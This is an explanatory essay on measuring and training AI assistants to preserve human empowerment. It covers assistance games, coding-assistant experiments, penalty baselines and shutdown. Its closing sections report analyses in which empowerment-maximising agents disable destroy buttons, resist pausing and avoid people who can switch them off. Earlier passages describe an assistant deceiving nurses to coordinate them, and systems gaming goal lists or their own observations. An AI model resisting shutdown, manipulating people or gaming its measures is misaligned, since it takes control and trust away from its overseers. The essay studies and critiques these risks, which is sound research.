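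The success rate is more informative than the bound. If users never got what they wanted but still satisfied 1.5 other goals on average, the bound would be 0.23 bits, because an observer can also learn something from consistent failure. A company would have to check that P was above the chance rate before treating a positive bound as a good sign. The logs also cover only what people achieve with the assistant, so they can't show whether users are losing the ability to manage without it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring but not for training, because a system rewarded according to a measurement will corrupt it.

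### Who chooses the goals

If all goals count alike, the result depends on how someone writes the list of goals. Suppose one assistant keeps eight different ward jobs open to Maria but closes off everything else. Another keeps open one ward job, a teaching post and her own nursing agency.

| | Each ward job is a separate goal | "Nursing on a ward" is one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ward jobs | 3 bits | 0 |
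| One ward job, teaching and the agency | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

Maria's options are the same in both columns. If the hospital that employs her supplied the list, it could make the assistant that keeps her on the wards look more empowering by describing ward jobs in more detail. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that lists can be manipulated, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a system maximising individual power could game the choice of goals.

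Heitzig and Potham suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal, so that no one has to choose the goals. But the useless switches would then add to a person's power again. If each setting of the panel counted as a goal, the person in the hall would have 6 bits of individual power with the doors locked and 2.32 with them open. Whoever decided how much detail the assistant's model of the world should include would then be choosing the goals.

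They also suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. That would leave out most trivial goals and require no data about Maria. But it might underrate people with unusual aims, since a model trained on what most people write would have learned more about getting promoted than about joining a convent.

A third option is to give more weight to the goals a person is likely to have, which would bring the measure closer to an assistant that learns what its user wants. The score would then have the problem of the fox and the grapes, because an assistant could raise Maria's score by leading her to want whatever she could already get. A list of goals that does not depend on her current wishes avoids this, just as Sen's approach takes account of what the contented disabled person still cannot do.

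Philosophers have had the same disagreement about capabilities. Sen held that weighing them against one another is "inescapably evaluational", meaning that no formula can remove the need for value judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Martha Nussbaum derived a list of central capabilities from the requirements of human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee them to everyone up to a certain threshold. A public list like this would be better than one a company kept private, because people could object to what it left out. But it would probably be too general for an assistant to use in deciding whether to mention a particular vacancy.

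### When the assistant misjudges the person

The calculation can also go wrong if the assistant is wrong about how the person behaves. Suppose it believes Maria's precision is β = 4, when it is really 2. It shows her 54 vacancies and calculates that she has 3.80 bits of power. She picks the job she wants only 12% of the time, and her real score is −0.31 bits, compared with 1.09 if it had shown her six. If it underestimated her precision as 1, it would show her only two vacancies, and her score would be 0.63 bits. In this example, overestimating her precision lowers her score more, but underestimating it would give the assistant a reason to narrow her choices for her own good.

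Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training gives a system a convenient but inaccurate model of people. A system rewarded for the power it calculates can increase its reward either by making Maria more capable or by overestimating how capable she is. The theorem about the floor does not prevent this, because it applies to the modelled person and holds for the real one only as far as the model is accurate. Researchers would have to test the model's predictions against what people do, preferably using data the assistant did not help choose.

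A system with an accurate model could still deceive people. Suppose the nurses on Maria's ward would all gain from covering one another's shifts, but each will do it only if she expects the others to. An assistant could falsely tell each nurse that the others had already agreed. They would then start covering for one another, and all of them would be better able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham accept that their system might manipulate people's expectations like this. They say it is unclear whether this would be undesirable, since the system would do it only when it increases people's power. It would be manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system for any gap between what people believe others will do and what it predicts they will do, which would also encourage it to share its predictions. This penalty would cover only beliefs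 about other people's behaviour, and Maria could have many other false beliefs that help her reach her goals.

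## Training assistants to increase human empowerment

Researchers who can measure how much control a person has can also train an assistant to increase it. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't first have to work out what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), imagine a robot that operates four doors. A robot that guesses where a person is heading might open door B when she wants door C. A robot that tried to increase her empowerment would open both. Opening door A or door D wouldn't increase her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

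Du and colleagues also imagine a person in a corridor blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end or clear a path. If it carries her, she gets to one place and does nothing herself, whereas a clear path lets her walk wherever she likes.

### Learning what the person wants

The main alternative is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined as a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, a number that measures how good the result is for the human, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human.

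"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a robot watches a person make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that took this as a clear preference for paperclips would make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each, which shows the robot that she wants both. Because they share the same reward, she has a reason to teach the robot what she values, and it has a reason to learn.

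Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that training assistants in assistance games is safer than training them on people's ratings. An assistant can earn a good rating by fooling the rater, but in an assistance game its score depends on what the person wants. It also has a reason to resolve its uncertainty about the person's goal before acting. However, designers must supply a range of possible goals and a model of how people behave when they pursue each one. Earlier work had mostly handled about ten possible goals.

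Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were possible. A simulated builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the builder needed 158 actions and the two completed 80%. If the assistant built a wall too high and the builder broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In later work on assistance games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which the person and the assistant can both learn near-optimal behaviour, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) examines how what a robot infers from one action depends on the person's whole way of acting.

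Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition treats the person's reward as fixed. If Maria came to enjoy running a team, an assistant based on this definition would conclude that she had always wanted to run one, even if its own advice had changed her mind. An assistant trained on empowerment doesn't need to make this inference, but it may ignore what she has plainly told it.

### Early methods

The methods from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what can go wrong. Du and colleagues added a person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant had:

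total reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The number c sets how much the person's empowerment counts. In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a small grid. The helper could move the blocks but was not told where she wanted to go. The test compared it with helpers that inferred her goal from her movements.

| Helper | She reached her goal from a corner | She reached her goal from the centre |
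|---|---|---|
| Chose between two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Chose between two possible goals, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Treated every square as a possible goal | 90% | 50% |
| Maximised her empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Inferring the goal worked best when the helper had a short list of possible goals that included the right one. In that case, the simulated person needed an average of 2.6 steps to reach her goal from the centre, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment helper. When the list was long or wrong, the helper sometimes placed a block on top of her goal. She then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new information. A real person would have complained, so goal inference would fail less often with real people than it did in this test.

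Calculating empowerment was too slow for a real-time game, so Du and colleagues used a rougher measure. The computer tried several random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the end positions. Variance depends on how far apart the positions are as well as how many there are. Two positions 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 but offer only 1 bit of empowerment, while ten positions spaced a metre apart have a variance of 8.25 and offer 3.32 bits. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues accept that the measure assumes noise is weak and the same everywhere.

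Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a marked site. An AI copilot could override their commands. It could not see the site, but its reward depended on whether the craft landed there. One version also received a small bonus that increased with the variance of the craft's possible end positions. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, mostly because the bonus led the copilot to steady the craft.

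Players agreed that the version with the bonus made parts of the game easier. They also rated it higher for leaving them enough control (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Some players said it gave them less control over sideways movement. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented players from landing. The good results therefore depended on a reward for landing as well as the empowerment bonus.

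Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator in which to try out actions. It earned reward for increasing the choice of another agent, called the leader, which they measured in three ways:

- the number of states the leader can reach in a given number of steps
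- the entropy of the states it is likely to reach
- the entropy of its next action alone

In one test, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead held the door open, and the leader got the apple on the other side. In another test, the apple lay in a dead end. Some helpers with short horizons blocked the entrance because a dead end offers few choices, which kept the leader from the apple it wanted. Helpers using Du and colleagues' method blocked the entrance at two of the three horizons that Franzmeyer and colleagues tried.

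Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a game of tag in which three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. Helpers rewarded for giving the leader more choice did better than helpers that shared the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because the measure of choice gave feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader or the leader left the field. But the leader was a program, so they could calculate how much choice it had directly from its policy, which they could not do with a person.

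The measure they used in tag, the entropy of the next action, would be a bad one for Maria's assistant. If she is equally likely to apply for any of four jobs, the entropy of her next action is 2 bits, and once she decides, it falls to zero. An assistant that maximised this measure would score higher by keeping her undecided.

### Learning effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants on effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. This partly answers Heitzig and Potham's criticism that channel capacity ignores the limits on how well people choose. The method uses contrastive learning with and without the person's action, as Song and colleagues' estimator did for AI agents, but here the difference between the two scores becomes the assistant's reward:

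reward = log₂ [probability of the future given her action / probability without knowing her action]

If the future that followed had an 80% chance given what she did and a 20% chance otherwise, the reward is 2 bits. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase its total reward over time, so it may give up some reward now to put her in a situation where her actions matter more. A version that considered only the next reward did much worse.

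Myers and colleagues also proved a theorem that links this objective to how well people reach their goals:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the person's effective empowerment summed over time, with later steps discounted. J is her average reward across all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β is the precision of her choices, and e is about 2.72. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so one unit of E is 1.44 bits. If β is 2 and E is 0.25, J must be at least 0.68. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a good average reward, but the reward may also be good when effective empowerment is low.

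The theorem makes two main assumptions:

1. *Skill coverage.* The person's possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so she is as likely to care about one state as about any other.
2. *Ergodicity.* From any starting point, some combination of behaviour by the person and the assistant can eventually reach every state.

It also requires a long horizon and a person who tends to choose the actions that better serve her goal. This last condition excludes Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' swapped-buttons case, in which someone kept pressing the wrong button but events still revealed her goal.

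These assumptions are demanding. The ergodicity assumption excludes permanent losses, such as a nurse being struck off the register for life, which are among the worst things an assistant could cause. Skill coverage gives useless switches as much weight as careers. The guarantee also covers only an average over all goals, so it offers little assurance about Maria's. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Having one would limit where they could go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them for that reason.

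Over a long enough horizon, the effect of any one action fades. The action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals the person's goal, which determines where she will spend her time. The proof relies on this information rather than on direct control, so in the limit the theorem is about how far her actions reveal what she wants.

The proof also has a gap. It first shows that a person's choice reveals at most (β/e)² about her goal. It then tightens this limit by multiplying it by the square of her expected reward, which the first result does not justify. Suppose she is equally likely to want either of two things, and β is 1. She chooses correctly 73% of the time, and her choice reveals 0.16 bits, more than the 0.10 that the tighter limit would allow. This example does not refute the theorem, because it involves a single choice and the theorem assumes a long horizon,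 but this step of the proof needs a better argument.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Myers and colleagues repeated Du and colleagues' grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, both methods eventually did equally well, though the new one learned more slowly. On the harder versions, the new method did much better, while the older one did worse than a helper that moved at random.

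They also tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the human cook. The table gives the average scores in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cook has different advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
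| Ring-shaped | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead because that made the cook's action matter more.

The assistant that inferred rewards was a weak baseline. It did no better than random actions in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third. Laidlaw and colleagues' later results suggest that a better-designed assistance game would be a stronger baseline. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people. Their method also requires the assistant to see each action the person takes, which is easy in a game but often impossible elsewhere. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could earn reward without helping anyone.

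### Stopping where a decision begins

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well and then go on to write something the programmer did not intend. The researchers' method, called Empower, trains a model to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. It needs only examples of finished code, with no ratings and no record of which suggestions people accepted. Training has four steps:

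1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the programmer wrote next, given the text so far.
3. Find the longest stretch whose total surprise, −log₂ of the probability of the whole stretch, stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch when it sees the text before the cut.

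Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3, and η is 1 bit.

| Token | Its probability | Probability of the stretch so far | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.47 bits |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.684 | 0.55 bits |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.205 | 2.28 bits |

The assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. For example, it might write the opening of a sorting command and let her decide what to sort by.

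A token's entropy limits effective empowerment, because the mutual information between the token and what follows can't exceed that entropy. If nearly everyone would write the same thing, writing it gives the programmer almost no effective empowerment, so the assistant might as well write it for her. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from the single token in the example and acknowledge that this estimate is rough.

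High entropy does not show that a choice matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, but the assistant would still stop there. Surprise also builds up with length. With a threshold of 1 bit, the assistant would stop after 68 tokens even if every token had a 99% probability and it had reached no decision point.

### Tests with simulated and real programmers

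Ellis and colleagues trained three small models on 4,138 programming problems. Another language model had written the example solutions, so these experiments used no code written by people, although the method is meant to learn from it. The threshold was 0.32 bits, so the assistant learned stretches of code with a probability of at least 80%. To test the assistants, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding its own code. The comparison assistants were the same models without this training, some with a cap on length, and versions trained to continue for 10, 20 or a random number of tokens.

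| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Solved with Empower | Solved with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower did best in every pairing, though its two-point lead in the fifth row could easily be due to chance. An early abstract reported an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained in the ordinary way. In the detailed results, the improvement over the 20-token version ranges from 31% to 191%, so the 192% figure is closer to the most favourable pairing than to the average. The abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning omits that figure.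 The comparisons also don't include a simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was best but not how much any of them helped.

Eighteen people then used two assistants, with neither they nor the researcher knowing which was which. One was a small Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without this training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, such as moving a player around a grid with lava squares, for up to 25 minutes without help and then for up to 15 minutes with each assistant.

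| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower corresponds to 14 of the 18 people (p = 0.015 on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.031). The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. Empower's acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms, but it made so many fewer suggestions that people accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the untrained model. They may have liked Empower because it interrupted them less. The study did not include an assistant trained to make short suggestions of random length, which might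 have pleased them just as much.

Ellis and colleagues chose a threshold of 4 bits after a pilot, so the assistant learned to continue as long as the whole stretch had more than a 1 in 16 chance. In the worked example, it would have continued past the fourth token, which had only a 30% probability. The assistant people preferred stopped sooner than the untrained one, but it did not reliably stop at every decision.

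### Did people become more autonomous?

These experiments mostly measured whether people completed a task and which assistant they liked. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval to conversations with greater potential to disempower them, so liking an assistant is weak evidence that it supports autonomy. Du and colleagues asked players about control, but the answers were inconclusive. The shorter suggestions in the coding study are better evidence because they left more of the program for people to write.

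Ellis and colleagues did not test what participants understood or could do afterwards. Participants worked on the same problem alone, then with one assistant, then with the other, so a better final program would not have shown that an assistant had taught them anything. Under one of the scores in the simulated tests, a correct solution loses value for every token the programmer reads and five times as much for every token she writes. That makes sense for an expert in a hurry, but a beginner may need to write the routine parts many times before she understands them.

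A predictable line of code can contain an important decision. Suppose Ines is writing software that calculates drug doses, and programmers round the result in the usual way 99% of the time. The entropy of that choice is only 0.08 bits, so an assistant trained with Empower would probably write the usual line for her. But if she can reliably change the dose by choosing another rule, she has one bit of empowerment over it. The usual rule could be dangerous for premature babies. She can still reject the suggestion, but only if she notices the choice.

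An assistant could handle this by marking lines with serious consequences and asking her to confirm them, however predictable they are. It would need information about what the software is for, but Ellis and colleagues deliberately withheld the problem description from the model that estimated the probabilities. Helping without asking about goals has this limitation because the probability of a line doesn't show whether a patient depends on it.

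Researchers could test how Empower affects independence by giving it to one group of junior programmers for several months, an ordinary coding assistant to a second group, and no assistant to a third. They would then take the assistants away and ask everyone to write a program, explain it and find faults in someone else's. The Empower group might do better than the group with the ordinary assistant because Empower leaves people the harder choices. It might also do worse than the group with no assistant, if writing routine code is how beginners learn to recognise those choices.

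## Human empowerment as a constraint on AI behaviour

The assistants in these experiments tried to give people more control. Most assistants have some other job, such as booking travel or writing code, and a developer could simply forbid them to damage the user's power while they do it. If Maria asks her assistant to organise her employment records, an assistant that maximised her power might look for job openings instead, because openings would add more to what she can do. An assistant with the constraint would organise the records, avoiding only methods that would damage her power.

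### Floors, starting points and penalties

Let I(t) be Maria's individual power at time t, the score in bits that combines her chances of reaching many possible goals. Let R be the assistant's success at its task. The rule could take several forms:

- *Fixed floor.* Maximise R, subject to I(t) ≥ m at all times, where m is a minimum such as 1 bit.
- *No decrease from the start.* Maximise R, subject to I(t) ≥ I(0) at all times.
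- *Penalty for loss.* Maximise R − λ × max(0, B − I(t)), where B is a baseline level of power and λ is the price of losing one bit.

Suppose Maria has 2 bits of power, and her hospital is about to close a ward, which will reduce her power to 1.4 bits if the assistant does nothing. These numbers are invented.

| What the assistant does | Task score | Maria's power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.4 bits |
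| Organises her records in a file she can open anywhere | 8 | 1.5 bits |
| Organises them faster, in a format only it can read | 10 | 1.1 bits |
| Ignores the records and finds her other openings | 0 | 1.9 bits |

A floor of 1 bit permits all four actions, so the assistant picks the locked format, which has the highest task score. The floor prevents the assistant from reducing Maria's empowerment below 1 bit but lets it take away any empowerment she has above that.

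The rule against any decrease forbids all four actions, including doing nothing, because the ward closure takes Maria below 2 bits whatever the assistant does. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that constraints on their long-term measure of power could create the same problem. A floor can also fail this way, for the people who most need help. If someone has 0.5 bits and the floor is 1, the rule forbids even an action that would raise her to 0.8.

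A penalty always leaves the assistant an action it can take, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. If the baseline is what happens when the assistant does nothing, the locked format reduces Maria's empowerment by 0.3 bits. With a penalty of 5 per bit, the locked format scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and still beats the open file, but with a penalty of 10 per bit it scores 7 and loses.

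Heitzig and Potham also suggest a rule with a longer time horizon. Within its limits, an assistant could serve its user in the ordinary way, for example by playing an assistance game. In the simplest version for one person, a future year in which the person has I bits of power gets a penalty of 2^(−I), so a year at 0 bits gets a penalty of 1 and a year at 2 bits gets 0.25. The assistant may take an action if the expected total penalty, with later years discounted, is no higher than if the person's power stayed at its present level for ever.

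Suppose Maria has 1 bit and each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Staying at 1 bit gives a total penalty of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A course that takes up all her time for a year and then leaves her with 2 bits has a penalty of 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.1 = 3.25, so the assistant may help her enrol. A contract that gives her 3 bits for two years and 0 bits from then on has a penalty of about 8.3, so the assistant must not sign her up. The rule against any decrease would have blocked both the course and the contract. But the discounted rule can still leave the assistant with no permitted action if Maria's prospects are getting worse for reasons it can't affect.

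### Compared with what?

Researchers faced the choice of baseline earlier, when they tried to stop AI systems from causing side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. It penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state:

penalty = average over all states x of max(0, reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from the present state)

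Reachability runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for states that take longer to reach. If a quarter of all states include an intact vase, and each has a reachability of 0.8, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2. The penalty for moving it to another shelf is very small, because the robot can put it back.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli published in 2020, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. The agent does not pursue them, but it keeps track of how well it could:

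penalty = average over the extra rewards of |value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

This penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages an agent from acquiring abilities that its task does not require.

Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the agent can still do, not what people can do. If an assistant already had the password to Maria's pension account and changed it without telling her, she would lose access to it, while the assistant could still reach everything it could before. Heitzig and Potham calculate their own measure, goal-attainment capability, for the person, and describe it as a hybrid of the two methods.

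Whichever quantity a developer measures, the baseline determines what the assistant is responsible for. The simplest baseline is the initial state, which makes the assistant responsible for everything that has happened since, including the ward closure. In the invented example, a penalty of 30 per bit and a baseline of 2 bits would lead the assistant to abandon the records and find Maria other openings, just as if it were maximising her power. The assistant would also be responsible for Maria's own decisions, so it would have a reason to stop her if she wanted to resign and join a convent.

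A developer could compare the present with what would have happened if the assistant had never acted. The assistant is then not to blame for the ward, but this baseline creates a different problem. Suppose the assistant's task was to renew Maria's nursing licence, which would otherwise have lapsed. If the penalty counted every departure from the baseline, the assistant would have a reason to let the licence lapse after receiving its reward. If the penalty counted only losses relative to the baseline, that reason would disappear, but the assistant could later take away as much power as the renewal had given Maria without penalty.

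Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing at that step. By then, Maria's licence and her resignation are both part of the baseline. This is the fairest way to judge a single action, but it handles slow change poorly. One letter written for Maria deprives her of very little practice, so a rule that ignored tiny losses would allow every letter. To catch gradual losses, a developer would also have to keep a record of what she could do at the start.

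### A year of reliance

None of these rules protects Maria from dependence if we always calculate her power with the assistant running. Suppose she has four possible goals and relies on the assistant for a year. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(4 × p²), where p is her chance of reaching each goal.

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching each goal with the assistant | 90% | 90% |
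| Power with the assistant | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits |
| Chance of reaching each goal without it | 70% | 50% |
| Unaided power | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |

While the assistant is running, her power stays above a floor of 1 bit, never falls below its starting level, and incurs no penalty for loss. Only a constraint on the power she has without the assistant detects the change.

The difference between the two scores grows from 0.73 to 1.70 bits here, but it would be a poor substitute because it would also grow if the assistant got better while Maria's skills stayed the same. If the assistant made all four goals certain and she could still reach each with 70% probability alone, the difference would be 1.03 bits even though her skills had not declined.

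Dependence also weakens any rule that compares the assistant's actions with doing nothing. At the start, if the assistant did nothing, Maria would have 0.97 bits. If it worked so carelessly that she reached each goal only 60% of the time, she would have 0.53 bits, which would count as a loss. A year later, she would have 0 bits if the assistant did nothing, so the same careless work would count as a benefit.

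Heitzig and Potham propose that the system plan using a model of the world that includes a chance, at every step, that it stops working temporarily or permanently. They set this chance higher than the rate at which the system discounts the future, and expect this to prevent policies that make people depend too much on the system.

The size of the chance matters a lot in Maria's case. Each step is a week, the future is discounted by 1% a week, and each week has the cost 2^(−I) used above. The table shows the constant level of power that would have the same total cost.

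| Assumed chance of permanent failure each week | Skills as at the start | Skills as after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 bits | 1.70 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.61 bits | 1.43 bits |
| 2% | 1.18 bits | 0.38 bits |

At a 2% failure rate, about two-thirds of the discounted future comes after the failure, so the system has a strong reason to keep Maria capable. But an assistant with that failure rate would have only about a 35% chance of lasting a year. The system would have to plan as though it were much less reliable than most products, which could make it reluctant to start long tasks. A direct constraint on unaided power would protect her skills without giving the system a false belief.

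Heitzig and Potham describe a harsher version in which the system assumes it may become corrupted and start trying to minimise human power. This would probably give the system a reason not to hold passwords it didn't need, because a corrupted successor could use them.

A strict constraint on unaided power would be too severe for many people. It would have stopped Ines from giving up routine coding, even though she gained far more than she lost. She should be able to waive the constraint for skills she is content to lose and keep it for those she would need in an emergency, such as finding a fault in a hospital's dosing software. Someone would also have to test her periodically without the assistant to check her unaided power, as the experiments on skill loss did.

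### Asimov's laws without words

Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known constraints on machines. A robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Robots cannot reliably interpret words such as "harm", and people dispute their meaning in court. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, therefore suggested replacing each law with a channel capacity.

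| Asimov's law | Replacement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do not harm people | Human empowerment | How far a person's actions can affect what she senses |
| Obey people | Transfer empowerment | How far a person's actions can affect what the robot senses |
| Protect yourself | Robot empowerment | How far the robot's actions can affect what it senses |

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocked a person's way but could not hurt the robot. Her empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, so a robot maximising it would move there and let her pass, without needing a rule about lasers. This happened only when she was close enough to cross within the few steps the calculation covered. They accept that such a robot might stop a bullet but would not account for the benefit of an environmental law that restricts people now to prevent damage decades later.

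They regard these measures as secondary to the robot's job. They also want robots to have a way to choose between actions that would do the job equally well, which empowerment could provide. Used only as a tie-breaker, empowerment would never leave a robot without a permitted action, but it would also rarely change anything, because two actions seldom do a job exactly equally well.

Ranking the three measures as strictly as Asimov ranked his laws does not work. Some action nearly always increases human empowerment slightly, so the robot would never consider the other two measures. Salge and Polani imagine a robot that must either scratch one person or let every robot on earth be destroyed. A strict ranking forbids the scratch, although people would be much worse off without any robots. They also describe a computer game in which a companion character followed a weighted sum of the measures.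 It first saved itself while the player took minor damage, then killed the enemies attacking the player. The player might well prefer this to losing the companion.

An AI guided only by the self-preservation measure would tend to avoid people who can switch it off. One simulated robot shut down whenever a person came too near, which reduced its own empowerment to zero. The companion in the game avoided standing in front of the player, who could shoot it, until its designers made it assume that the player never would. That assumption would be wrong for an off switch, because people need to be able to use it. Transfer empowerment has the opposite effect, because it was highest at the distance where a small movement by the person could stop the robot.

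Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough period would obey people and protect itself without separate measures for either, because people can do more with a robot that works.

### Confirmation, commitments and shutdown

Heitzig and Potham reached similar conclusions by analysing an agent that maximises human power "softly", meaning it usually, but not always, picks the best action. The only experiment in their 2025 paper used a small grid world. In all five training runs, the agent fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way, without knowing where she wanted to go. Their results on confirmation, commitments and shutdown come from mathematical analysis of very simple situations.

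Suppose a person wants the agent to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer by mistake one time in ten. The agent decides in advance how many times in a row she must give the same answer before it acts, and starts again if her answers differ. Each answer takes one step, and each step's delay reduces the value of reaching her goal by 1%. The formula that Heitzig and Potham derive gives these values for her capability:

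| Matching answers required | Capability for each goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The agent therefore asks her to confirm once and then obeys. If she made a mistake only one time in a hundred, it would obey immediately. It never refuses permanently, because then she could reach neither goal. An agent that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not account for her mistakes.

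The calculation treats each mistake as an independent slip, but people learn to click "yes" without reading, so a second answer may repeat the first mistake. Confirmation also doesn't help someone with a false belief. If Maria wrongly thinks that resigning in March won't affect her pension, she will confirm her resignation as often as the assistant asks.

The agent also makes binding commitments where it can. Heitzig and Potham prove that a perfectly rational person does at least as well, and usually better, if the agent commits to what it would have done anyway, because she can plan around it. If Maria knows that her assistant will never send a letter she hasn't approved, she can let it draft an angry one. In the 2025 version, the agent assumes that people expect the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage commitments, not because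 it is realistic.

The shutdown results are less reassuring. Heitzig and Potham give the agent a pause button, which the person can press again to restart the agent, and a destroy button. The agent can disable either one. In most cases it leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help.

The agent does not always allow itself to be paused either. A working pause button adds one bit to the person's power, because she can choose whether the agent runs. In one simulation, she had 100 bits with the agent active and 90 with it paused, so each pause reduced her power by 10 bits while it lasted. The agent kept the pause button working only if it expected her to press it less than about one time in eleven. With a gap of 20 bits, the paper's approximate formula lowers this threshold to about one in twenty. The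 gap is larger when a user has lost the ability to manage alone, so the agent then has more reason to resist being paused. The threshold for the destroy button is much lower. With a gap of 10 bits and pauses expected 5% of the time, the formula implies that the agent would leave that button working only if it expected her to press it less than about once in a thousand steps.

The problem remains if the assistant is constrained to preserve Maria's power instead of maximising it. If her power must never fall, and it includes what she can do with the assistant's help, then letting her switch the assistant off breaks the rule. Counting only what she can do without the assistant avoids this conflict, because switching it off doesn't change that. But the assistant might still resist shutdown to finish its task. Developers would be wise to make accepting shutdown a separate rule that outranks any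 calculation of power, as Microsoft's draft code does.

### People who want fewer options

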